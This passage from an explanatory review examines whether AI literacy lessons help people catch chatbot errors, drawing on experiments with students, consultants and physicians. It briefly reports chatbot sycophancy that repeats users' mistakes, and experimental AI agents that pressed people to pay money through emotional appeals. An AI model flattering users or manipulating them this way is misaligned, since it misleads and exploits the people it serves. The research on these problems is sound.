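| | Four-minute text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | No lesson | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| | Two-hour workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Peters and Scharlau | Neutral instruction | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
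| | Told to stay sceptical | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 0.45 |

In Paderborn, neither discrimination nor the threshold changed much, so the instruction to be sceptical did not make people noticeably more suspicious. Peters and Scharlau also compared how well people sorted with the advice and without it. When the advice was right, people told to be sceptical gained slightly less from it. When it was wrong, there was only weak evidence that it hurt their sorting less. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit from the instruction.

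The two sets of instructions differed little, since both groups knew the AI could make mistakes. But that makes the result more relevant to chatbots, whose users have usually seen a notice that answers may be wrong. Another reminder may add little. Timing could also matter. Peters and Scharlau cite Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), who found that a disclaimer reduced overreliance when it stayed on screen throughout. Participants in Paderborn read their instructions once, then judged 216 images. The warnings above phishing emails appeared when people were deciding, and they worked much better than the training pages.

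### Lessons about asking and refusing

Judging an answer is only part of using AI carefully. People can avoid errors by not asking a chatbot questions it is likely to get wrong, and they can make errors more likely by including a mistake in the prompt.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested lessons on which health questions to ask ChatGPT. They analysed answers from 592 Australian adults without a university education who had recently used ChatGPT. Some watched an animation, some saw a series of images and the rest got neither. Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For riskier questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 without a lesson, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For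 less risky questions, the lessons made no difference.

This change was more selective than the one in Estonia. People trusted ChatGPT's responses less after the lessons, but they did not reject it for every use. However, Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, and people with a worrying test result may not do what they told a survey. The trial also did not test whether anyone could recognise a wrong medical answer. Learning to keep risky questions away from ChatGPT gives people no practice in judging the answers if they ask anyway.

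*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) looked at errors that start with the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. If the purchasing employee writes that supplier B is obviously cheapest and asks for a comparison, the chatbot may base its report on her mistake. Reading the report critically may not help her, because she already believes the error.

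Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. They did two tasks before the training and two after. Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people got five general tips on prompting, while 32 learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt or asking the chatbot for criticism and evidence.

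The sycophancy lesson changed GPT-4o's advice but did not make people's final rankings more accurate. After the lesson, the odds that GPT-4o put a person's wrong items in the same positions as she had were 74% lower than in the comparison group, but it still repeated her wrong items about as often. On a related measure, the sycophancy group had started out with more copying than the other group, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal. Both groups learned about AI and got prompting tips, so the experiment tests only what the extra teaching added, not whether the shared lesson helped.

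People can also go along with what a chatbot urges them to do, rather than with its factual claims. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson called LLMimic, in which people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, copied example answers to questions, and chose between responses to earn a reward. They also saw how a model can learn to persuade with emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

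The 274 participants, all adults in the US, then each met one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no particular reason, and the third recommended hotels, some of them marked as "featured". People who had taken the role-play lesson had 42% lower odds of going along with the agent. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 4% to 65% lower. The proportion who went along was lower for all three agents.

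It is harder to tell whether this was better judgement. Refusing to pay the second agent was right, but refusing to give to a real charity may be a false alarm, and the lesson seems to have led to both kinds of refusal. Fan and colleagues point to signs that people did distinguish between the two agents. Among those who paid, people who took the lesson gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they may reflect which people chose to pay rather than how the lesson affected them.

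In the role-play experiment, stated trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the lesson as after the history video, yet people from the lesson gave in less often. Lower trust therefore can't explain the difference between the groups. Something else in the lesson must have mattered, perhaps the examples of manipulation. If so, the lesson may not help people spot a wrong delivery cost, which involves no emotional appeal.

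Changing what people believe about AI can also have uncertain effects on what they do. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who watched the companion video believed more strongly that the models have mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A second experiment with 604 people confirmed this, but found only "nuanced effects" on how much people relied on the models' answers.

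### Why the results differ

A lesson's content seems to matter most when it gives people a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. Chiang and Yin's early text did this by explaining that a model does worse on unfamiliar data, so people could check how unfamiliar each case was. The French pupils could look for missing information in a prompt, and the Australians could ask whether a health question needed a clinician.

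The Estonian students had no such clue. They had read that ChatGPT can fail at maths and logic, but all eight puzzles involved maths and logic, so the warning gave them good reason to be more suspicious of every answer without helping them choose which to reject. If the test had mixed puzzles with translations, the same text might have raised d′, because students could have limited their doubts to the puzzles.

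Practice is the most obvious difference between the French workshop and the Estonian text. The French pupils spent part of their two hours predicting whether a prompt would work and then finding out. The test two days later was almost the same task on other subjects: they had to decide whether to use similar prompts. The Estonian students read about errors and then had to find some. In the skid courses, too, learners took away what they had practised more than what their instructors had meant to teach. But He and colleagues' debugging exercise suggests that practice does not guarantee success, and Morrill and Noetel apparently got good results with reading alone.

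The effect of length is harder to judge, because the longest lesson also included the most practice. Two hours of lecture alone might have worked no better than four minutes of reading. A short lesson can also be enough if it teaches only one simple thing, such as which questions to take to a doctor.

Nobody has shown that the effects last. The Estonian students started their puzzles immediately after reading, and the role-play, sycophancy and Paderborn experiments also tested people soon after teaching them. The French pupils faced a harder test because they waited two days, but that is still short compared with the months over which complacency develops. The gains from computer security lessons faded within months, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the gains from AI lessons last longer.

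The two school studies can't by themselves show that reading makes people suspicious while practice makes them discerning. The pupils differed in age and country, and one study had them judge finished answers while the other had them judge prompts. The Estonian study was randomised but tiny, and the French one was larger but not randomised. Neither study's change in d′ is clear enough to rule out chance. A study would need about 250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the Estonian fall in accepted wrong answers, and over 200 for the French difference in d′.

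The contrast supports two narrower conclusions. First, a lesson about AI's faults can make people reject correct answers more often without clearly making them accept fewer wrong ones, so teaching people about hallucinations shouldn't be assumed harmless. Second, a two-hour lesson can change how pupils use a chatbot two days later, at least when they have practised something similar. Follow-up questions were twice as common in the workshop group.

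A better test would randomly assign students from the same schools to read about AI errors, practise finding them for the same length of time, or do neither. All the students would then check the same mix of right and wrong answers, on tasks they were able to judge, that week and again a few months later. None of the experiments so far closely resembles the purchasing employee's situation, and even the tests on consultants given an overview of prompting and on trained physicians have limits.

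Whether a lesson is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half the answers in the Estonian experiment were wrong, far more than most people would accept from a tool they use every day. If one answer in ten were wrong and students behaved as they did in the experiment, the text would help them catch about 0.7 more errors in every 100 answers but lead them to reject about 16 more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error did over 22 times as much harm as a needless rejection. With the French pupils' rates and one poor prompt in ten, the threshold is about three times.

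## Does fluency with AI breed overconfidence?

The lessons in Estonia and France dealt largely with how chatbots fail. Many workplace courses spend more time on how to get good results. If the risk compensation view is right, those courses should make people check the AI's answers less. A large experiment with management consultants comes close to testing this, because some of them had a lesson in prompting before they worked on a problem that the AI was likely to get wrong.

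### A prompting lesson for consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The "jagged frontier" is the paper's term for the uneven limits of what AI can do. AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, which involved 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The other half got a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders changed what the figures meant. Anyone who pasted all the material into GPT-4 would get a recommendation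 for the wrong brand.

In each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to use it. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the overview, which was about 30 minutes of fluency training. People heard about good practice, saw it applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on a problem they had just solved without it. Those who were about to get the business case also saw an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and heard that they should not rely on it heavily for such work.

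| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview | p-value, GPT-4 with and without overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Business case** | | | | |
| Right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% | 0.08 |
| Average time (minutes) | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 | 0.02 |
| Coherence of the writing (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 0.10 |
| **New shoe** | | | | |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| Time to reach the last question (minutes) | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.9 | 0.14 |

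GPT-4 clearly made people worse at the business case. Without it, 84% found the right brand, compared with 71% (84 of 119) of those who used GPT-4 without the overview and 60% (75 of 125) of those who used it with the overview. The evidence that the overview made things worse still is weaker. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large between the two GPT-4 groups about one time in 12. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 22 percentage points fewer right answers to 1 point more. Candelon and colleagues write that the trained group did "considerably worse", which describes the averages fairly but suggests more certainty than the test supports.

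The difference in time is much more certain. People who had seen the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than other GPT-4 users. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for how long each person had spent on an earlier case, the gap grew to six and a half minutes and became very unlikely to be due to chance.

On the shoe tasks, the overview raised quality slightly, by 0.18 points, as intended. When designers who specialised in shoes graded the work again, people given the overview still scored higher, though the difference was borderline statistically significant.

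### Why the trained group might have done worse

Candelon and colleagues wondered whether training had made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The results largely fit that explanation. People spent less time on the case, produced more polished work and, it seems, were wrong more often. In terms of the checking rule, the training may have raised s, the chance people thought they had of noticing an error without looking for it.

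But this explanation depends entirely on confidence, and the paper reports no measure of it. The shorter time could also have another cause. Someone who has just learned to write good prompts may need fewer attempts and still read the interview notes as carefully as anyone else.

The shoe tasks may help explain why the overview group spent less time on the business case. On the shoe tasks, people who had seen the overview were no faster than other GPT-4 users and may have been a little slower. If better prompting simply made people quicker, it should have saved time on both kinds of work. But people working on the shoe had to stay until the session ended, while those with the business case could submit their answer and move on. The overview group may have hurried only when they could gain by finishing early. However, BCG did not reward speed on either kind of work, and it told supervisors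 who the top 20% of performers were, so people had a good reason to get the answer right. The comparison is only suggestive, because it is between different people doing different work.

GPT-4 may also have given trained participants more persuasive answers. Many participants told Candelon and colleagues that they had found its reasons very convincing, although the model had chosen a brand first and produced the reasons afterwards. Better prompts would have produced more convincing reasons for the wrong brand. If so, the quality of the argument misled people, and they need not have become more confident in their own skill. The coherence scores fit this explanation, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

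Graders also scored wrong recommendations about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher when people had used GPT-4. That would put them at around 7 out of 10, while right recommendations by people without AI averaged 6. The graders did not know which brand was right. A manager who didn't know either, and who read both reports, would probably have preferred the wrong one.

A third possibility is that people did what they had practised, like the learner drivers on skid courses. They heard a warning about GPT-4, but they spent the practice session giving it a problem very much like the one they were about to get. If it handled that problem well, the practice may have reassured them enough to outweigh the warning.

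The overview probably did not lead more people to use GPT-4, since nearly everyone with access used it anyway. But it may have led them to hand over more of the work.

The text about ChatGPT's faults made students in Estonia more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. The warning did not have that effect on the consultants, who would have benefited from any increase in suspicion because GPT-4's recommendation was wrong for all of them. Without a version of the case in which GPT-4 was right, nobody can calculate a false alarm rate or d′ for the experiment. The result shows how people did when they should have been suspicious, but not whether the overview made them better or worse at telling when to be suspicious.

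Whether such an overview does more good than harm depends on how often people meet a task like the business case. Suppose one task in 20 is like that, and the overview lowers the share of right answers on those tasks by 10.6 points. It would then cause about one extra wrong recommendation in every 190 tasks, while slightly improving work on the 180 or so tasks of other kinds. That may be worthwhile for a firm that sells shoe ideas, but not if the wrong recommendation closed a factory.

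All of this evidence comes from a single case and the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Far more capable models have replaced it, and they might get the same case right. The consultants also had only half an hour of training, on a kind of tool that most people had first heard of a few months earlier. They were hardly fluent, so the experiment shows what may happen when people start learning to use AI, but it is much weaker evidence about people who have used AI every day for two years.

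### People who say they know more about AI

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports in full the two logic-problem experiments behind Robin Welsch's remark that AI literacy brings overconfidence. Both experiments measured confidence. In the first, 246 people answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help, and had to ask it about each one. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so most of their score probably came from ChatGPT.

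People were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, rating their confidence at 82 and 77 respectively on a scale from 0 to 100. When a right answer and a wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People who decide what to check by how sure they feel would therefore often check right answers and skip wrong ones.

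Afterwards, everyone filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their own AI literacy. The items fell into three groups: technical understanding (how AI works), critical appraisal (judging AI and its risks) and practical application (using it). The second experiment, in which 245 people used ChatGPT, followed the same procedure but promised participants a bonus for guessing their scores accurately. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

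| Self-rated literacy | Overestimate of own score, first experiment | Second experiment | Average confidence in answers, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Practical application | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Even the largest correlation with overestimation, 0.21 for self-reported technical understanding, is small. It accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in how far they overestimated. Nearly everyone was overconfident. People with average technical understanding guessed about 3.5 points too high, compared with about 4.3 points for those one standard deviation above average and about 2.7 for those one standard deviation below.

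Practical application, the part of the questionnaire closest to fluency, had the weakest link with overestimation. This makes the experiments harder to cite as evidence against fluency programmes. But people who rated themselves as good at using AI were also more confident in their individual answers, and they did not score significantly higher. This is some sign that they felt more capable than they were, though it does not show up clearly in their estimates of their total scores.

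The chatbot may not have caused the overconfidence either. The second experiment included 207 people who worked without AI. They got 9.7 right but thought they had got 13.6, an overestimate of 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the people who used ChatGPT. In the first experiment, AI users had seemed more biased than people without AI, but that comparison used a sample from an earlier study. When Fernandes and colleagues recruited both groups themselves, the difference disappeared. A bonus for accuracy did not eliminate the overconfidence, though it was only 50 pence.

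In the first experiment, 59% of people described trusting ChatGPT heavily, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. Another 13% described it as a partner with whom they had solved the problems together. Both groups got about 13 problems right, but the "partners" thought they had got 18 right and the first group thought 17. Working more closely with the chatbot may make people feel that they are contributing when they are not. However, only 31 people were in the partner group, so this needs further research before anyone bases a course on it.

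### Why the correlation can't show what a course would do

Nobody in these experiments took a course, and Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with little knowledge of AI may overrate it. The whole correlation could come from a habit of giving oneself good marks. If that habit correlates at about 0.46 with both technical understanding and overestimation, and nothing else links the two, the correlation between them will be

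0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.21

That is the figure in the first experiment. This could happen even if knowledge of AI had no effect on anyone's judgement. One test would be to check whether people who rate their AI literacy highly also overestimate their scores when they work without AI. If they do, the cause is probably a habit of rating themselves too highly. Fernandes and colleagues say they did not give the questionnaire to the group without AI, so this remains unknown.

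Another weakness is that people filled in the literacy questionnaire after attempting the problems. Someone who believed she had solved 18 out of 20 with ChatGPT's help had a new reason to rate herself as good with AI. If that happened, overconfidence raised the literacy scores, and the headline has cause and effect backwards.

Overestimating a score is also different from checking too little. To find out what a course does, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, test both what they know and what they think they know, and record what they check. The BCG experiment randomly assigned people to training. Fernandes and colleagues measured confidence properly but did not train anyone. Neither study recorded checks in a way that would show whether training changes them.

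### Experience and the willingness to follow advice

Other researchers have looked at what people do with an AI's advice, which is closer to checking than guessing one's own score is. The largest of these studies, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that automation bias is greatest among people who know a little about AI. People often cite this finding to argue that a little knowledge is dangerous. The study's 9,000 participants in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

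The researchers combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. According to their model, someone with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing their answer after hearing from the AI. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the index and fell to 16% at the top.

The drop at the top of the scale is less impressive than it sounds. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. For the highest score anyone reached, the published coefficients give a chance of about 19%, which is hardly lower than for complete beginners. Very few people scored near that end of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

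The same coefficients imply that the curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below 0.31. So if the model is right, most participants were in the range where people with more experience followed the AI more often. The raw averages peak at a lower score, close to that of the typical participant. Either way, the rise is better established than the fall, which gives some support to people who worry about short courses.

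But people can change their answers without overrelying on advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the figures combine changes made after both kinds. A person who changed 25% of her answers may have been following good advice that a beginner would have ignored. The curve shows how willing people were to follow advice, but judging how well they chose which advice to follow would require separate figures for right and wrong advice at each level of experience.

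Skill at the task itself also mattered. For each additional practice aircraft that people identified correctly, they were about one percentage point less likely to change an answer on the AI's advice. This fits the earlier point that confidence in one's own knowledge can protect against automation bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* tested 236 West Point cadets on the same aircraft and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. The cadets knew more about AI and had used it more, but they changed their answers only about half as often. If fluency made people credulous, the cadets should have followed the AI's advice more readily.

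The cadets' trust was also better calibrated to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The other young people changed theirs about equally often, in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases. General suspicion would not explain why the cadets responded differently to the two descriptions.

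The cadets' opinions of AI show the same distinction between enthusiasm and trust. They were more likely than the others to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it. But on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the others agreed.

There is a simpler explanation for much of this: the cadets' independence may owe more to their skill at identifying aircraft, or to greater effort, than to anything they had learned about AI. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the comparison group identified only 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who can do a task have less reason to change their answers and are better able to recognise bad advice. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the others, when chatbots were widely familiar.

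### Checking less or checking differently

A person who has used AI for a year may check fewer of its outputs than a beginner, either because she has become careless or because she has learned which ones need checking. Research on student writers shows that most of the usual measures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* surveyed 382 students at an American university and sorted them by how they used AI in their writing. The largest group, at 34%, were "strategic" users, who decided for themselves what to use AI for and evaluated its output. Only 4.5% were "dependent", meaning they let AI do the thinking. Students who found AI more useful and easier to use tended to rely on it more. AI literacy was related instead to which type of user they were.

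If that is right, a course that makes students more literate would change how they use AI, but not necessarily reduce how much they use it. A course that makes them more enthusiastic would increase their use without necessarily changing how they go about it. Fluency programmes usually try to increase both literacy and enthusiasm. In interviews, students also described moving from dependent towards strategic use as they gained experience, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the risk compensation view.

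The strategic users nevertheless scored lowest on the survey's measures of success. The paper attributes this to the questions, which asked students what they had achieved by using AI. A student who writes most of an essay herself will report achieving little with AI, and so score poorly. An employer who judges a fluency programme by asking staff how much AI has helped them would make the same mistake and rate the most dependent employees as the most successful.

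But these students also rated their own literacy and reported their own habits. Similar self-ratings were associated with overconfidence in the logic experiments and with reported careful use here. Both could be true of the same person, since she may believe she checks everything important but be wrong about what is important.

Records of behaviour avoid this problem but can be incomplete. For example, Anthropic's logs of Claude conversations don't include any checking that people do elsewhere.

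The BCG experiment suggests why experience may not be enough to teach people when to rely on AI. Candelon and colleagues found that the more people changed GPT-4's draft on the shoe tasks, the worse their final work was. Each 10% departure from the draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the ranking. Some of those who changed more may have been weaker writers, but the figures suggest that many would have done better to leave the draft alone. On the business case, consultants from the same firm accepted an answer they should have rejected. Even those who had done best on an earlier problem without AI did 17% worse on the case when they had GPT-4. They knew the work well, but they did not know whether GPT-4 could handle this particular task.

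Suppose the purchasing employee now uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, to collect prices and fill in orders. It takes 100 steps and gets 5 wrong. In her first week, she reads every step, gets tired, and notices 2 of the errors. A year later, she skips 80 steps and carefully checks the 20 of the kinds she has seen it get wrong before. If those 20 include 4 of the errors and she finds three quarters of them, she catches 3, one more than in her first week, while reading a fifth as many steps.

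Then her firm switches to a new agent with different weaknesses, and she keeps reading the same 20 steps. If those steps are now no more likely than the others to contain an error, they will include only 1 of the 5 errors on average, and she will catch it three times out of four. She used to catch 3 errors and now catches fewer than 1, though her habits and confidence haven't changed. An employer who counted the steps she approved without reading would get 80 both before and after the switch.

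## Do trained professionals catch AI errors?

The BCG consultants had half an hour of training, mostly on getting good results. A team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, has run three trials with physicians in Pakistan who had spent far longer learning about AI. Before the first two trials, all the physicians completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Unlike the Estonian students, the physicians also had expert knowledge to check the answers against.

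In each trial, physicians had about 75 minutes to diagnose up to six vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in then scored that physician's reasoning as a percentage.

| Trial | Physicians | What one group had and the other did not | Effect on average score, with plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
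| First | 58 | Access to GPT-4o | 27.5 points higher (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Second | 44 | Planted errors in half of GPT-4o's recommendations | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Third | 72 | An accuracy figure and a traffic light beside ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations | 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) |

Training does not appear in the third column, because every physician in every trial had it.

### Physicians with and without a chatbot

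In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Nature Health), half the physicians could consult GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. They averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only the usual resources. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians got only about 70% of the improvement they could have had by submitting its answers unchanged. But LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. According to Qazi, the AI seems to have missed warning signs and details of the patient's situation in these cases. Accepting every AI answer would have raised the physicians' average score but lowered their scores on some of the cases where their own judgement was better.

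The 27.5-point difference in the LUMS trial is the effect of giving GPT-4o to people who had already taken the course. The trial therefore did not test LUMS's conclusion that access to AI is not enough and that training in critical evaluation is essential, though the conclusion may be true.

An earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-4 to half of its 50 physicians. It raised their scores by only 2 points, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Comparing the two trials gives only weak evidence that the Lahore course caused the larger gain there, because the American physicians already scored 74% without AI, leaving them much less room to improve, and the trials used different models. The American researchers suggested that poor prompting might explain their result, but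 they did not test this, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

### When half the advice was wrong

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in summer 2025. All 44 physicians could choose to look at GPT-4o's recommendation for each of six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

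Physicians who got only sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those who got the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. For the accuracy of the diagnosis each physician thought most likely, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%. That measure gives half marks for a reasonable alternative, so these averages are not quite the share of cases physicians got right.

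These averages understate the effect of each error, because three of the six cases had no planted error. If the errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss in the faulty cases was closer to 40 points among those who did.

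The course had taught these physicians to evaluate AI output, and they were still vulnerable to errors in it. But as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it neither measures the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. To find out how much the course protects people, researchers would have to calculate

protection from training = points lost by untrained physicians − points lost by trained physicians

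The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the damage, but if they would have lost 8, it made physicians more gullible, as the risk compensation view predicts. Estimating the difference between trained and untrained physicians as precisely as the trial estimated the 14 points would take roughly four times as many physicians, or about 176.

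The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone, or only worse than colleagues with good advice. Physicians without a chatbot averaged 42.6% in the first trial, compared with 73.3% in this one, but the cases may not have been equally hard.

### Bias or bad information

People do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, whoever gives it, so the second trial may not show any special tendency to trust AI.

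An experiment that Sánchez reviews supports this reading. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A physician who would be misled by a senior colleague in the same way needs practice in weighing advice more than a course about AI.

However, automation bias includes following a machine despite contrary evidence, and the vignettes were supposed to contain such evidence. If physicians could have identified the errors from the symptoms and test results they were given, "bad information" does not fully explain why they accepted them. The trial would have better distinguished automation bias from bad information if it had shown that physicians could solve the same cases without advice.

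Even if physicians have such a weakness, making them sceptical of everything an AI tells them would be a poor remedy. The physicians in the first trial would have scored higher by taking more of GPT-4o's advice, so a course that made them reject more of it indiscriminately would probably have lowered their scores. If an error lowers a score by 28 points but only one recommendation in 20 contains an error, the average loss is 1.4 points per case, far less than the 27.5 points physicians gained from having the chatbot.

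In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with the help of an AI, which was wrong in only 120 of them. Twelve assessments met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. That is about one in 440 of all assessments, but one in ten of those where the AI was wrong. A hospital would care about both rates, since the first measures the overall danger and the second measures how well its pathologists guard against the AI's errors.

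Rare errors are not necessarily easier to catch, though. The physicians in Lahore encountered three errors in just over an hour, which may have made them more careful. Someone who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has had much more time to become complacent.

### Experience helps but does not protect

Before chatbots, researchers had found that specialists follow wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in an experiment published in 2023, which Sánchez reviewed. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

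| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's rating was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated the image correctly about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. Their advantage came from knowing mammograms rather than AI. This fits the finding that people who were better at identifying aircraft changed their answers less often on an AI's advice. In the mammogram experiment, the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a real screening system, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong AI ratings can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how many cancers a clinic would miss.

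An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. A course that teaches people to question an AI's statements may not help much with omissions, because there is no statement to question. The purchasing employee has the same difficulty if her chatbot leaves the cheapest supplier out of the table.

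AI can change how confident professionals feel without changing their decisions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their first assessments after seeing the AI's. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed. When they changed only how confident they felt, they were reassured without finding new evidence, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

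Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied second-year medical students, who had neither the radiologists' experience nor the Lahore physicians' 20 hours of training. After an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 were equally accurate both times. The students who had done worst on their own improved most.

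Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, because students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. But the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether the influence was good. A student who changes her ranking has good reason to call the AI influential, even if she suspects the change was a mistake. The 26 students whose accuracy fell are better evidence of a problem, but the study had no group that skipped the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture raised or lowered that number.

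### What happens when accuracy pays

If people accept wrong AI answers because they don't bother to check them, paying them for accuracy should help. Two sets of experiments tested this. The participants were members of the public rather than professionals and had no AI lesson, but the results bear on how much of the problem is a lack of effort.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

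People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.6, and the threshold for rejecting an answer is about 1.1. The French pupils who attended the workshop had a similar d′ but a much lower threshold, so the chatbot users needed much stronger doubts before they rejected an answer.

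Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This improved performance, but a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate. Shaw told PsyPost that the key issue is calibration, and that surrender is not always bad because AI can improve people's judgement in many settings.

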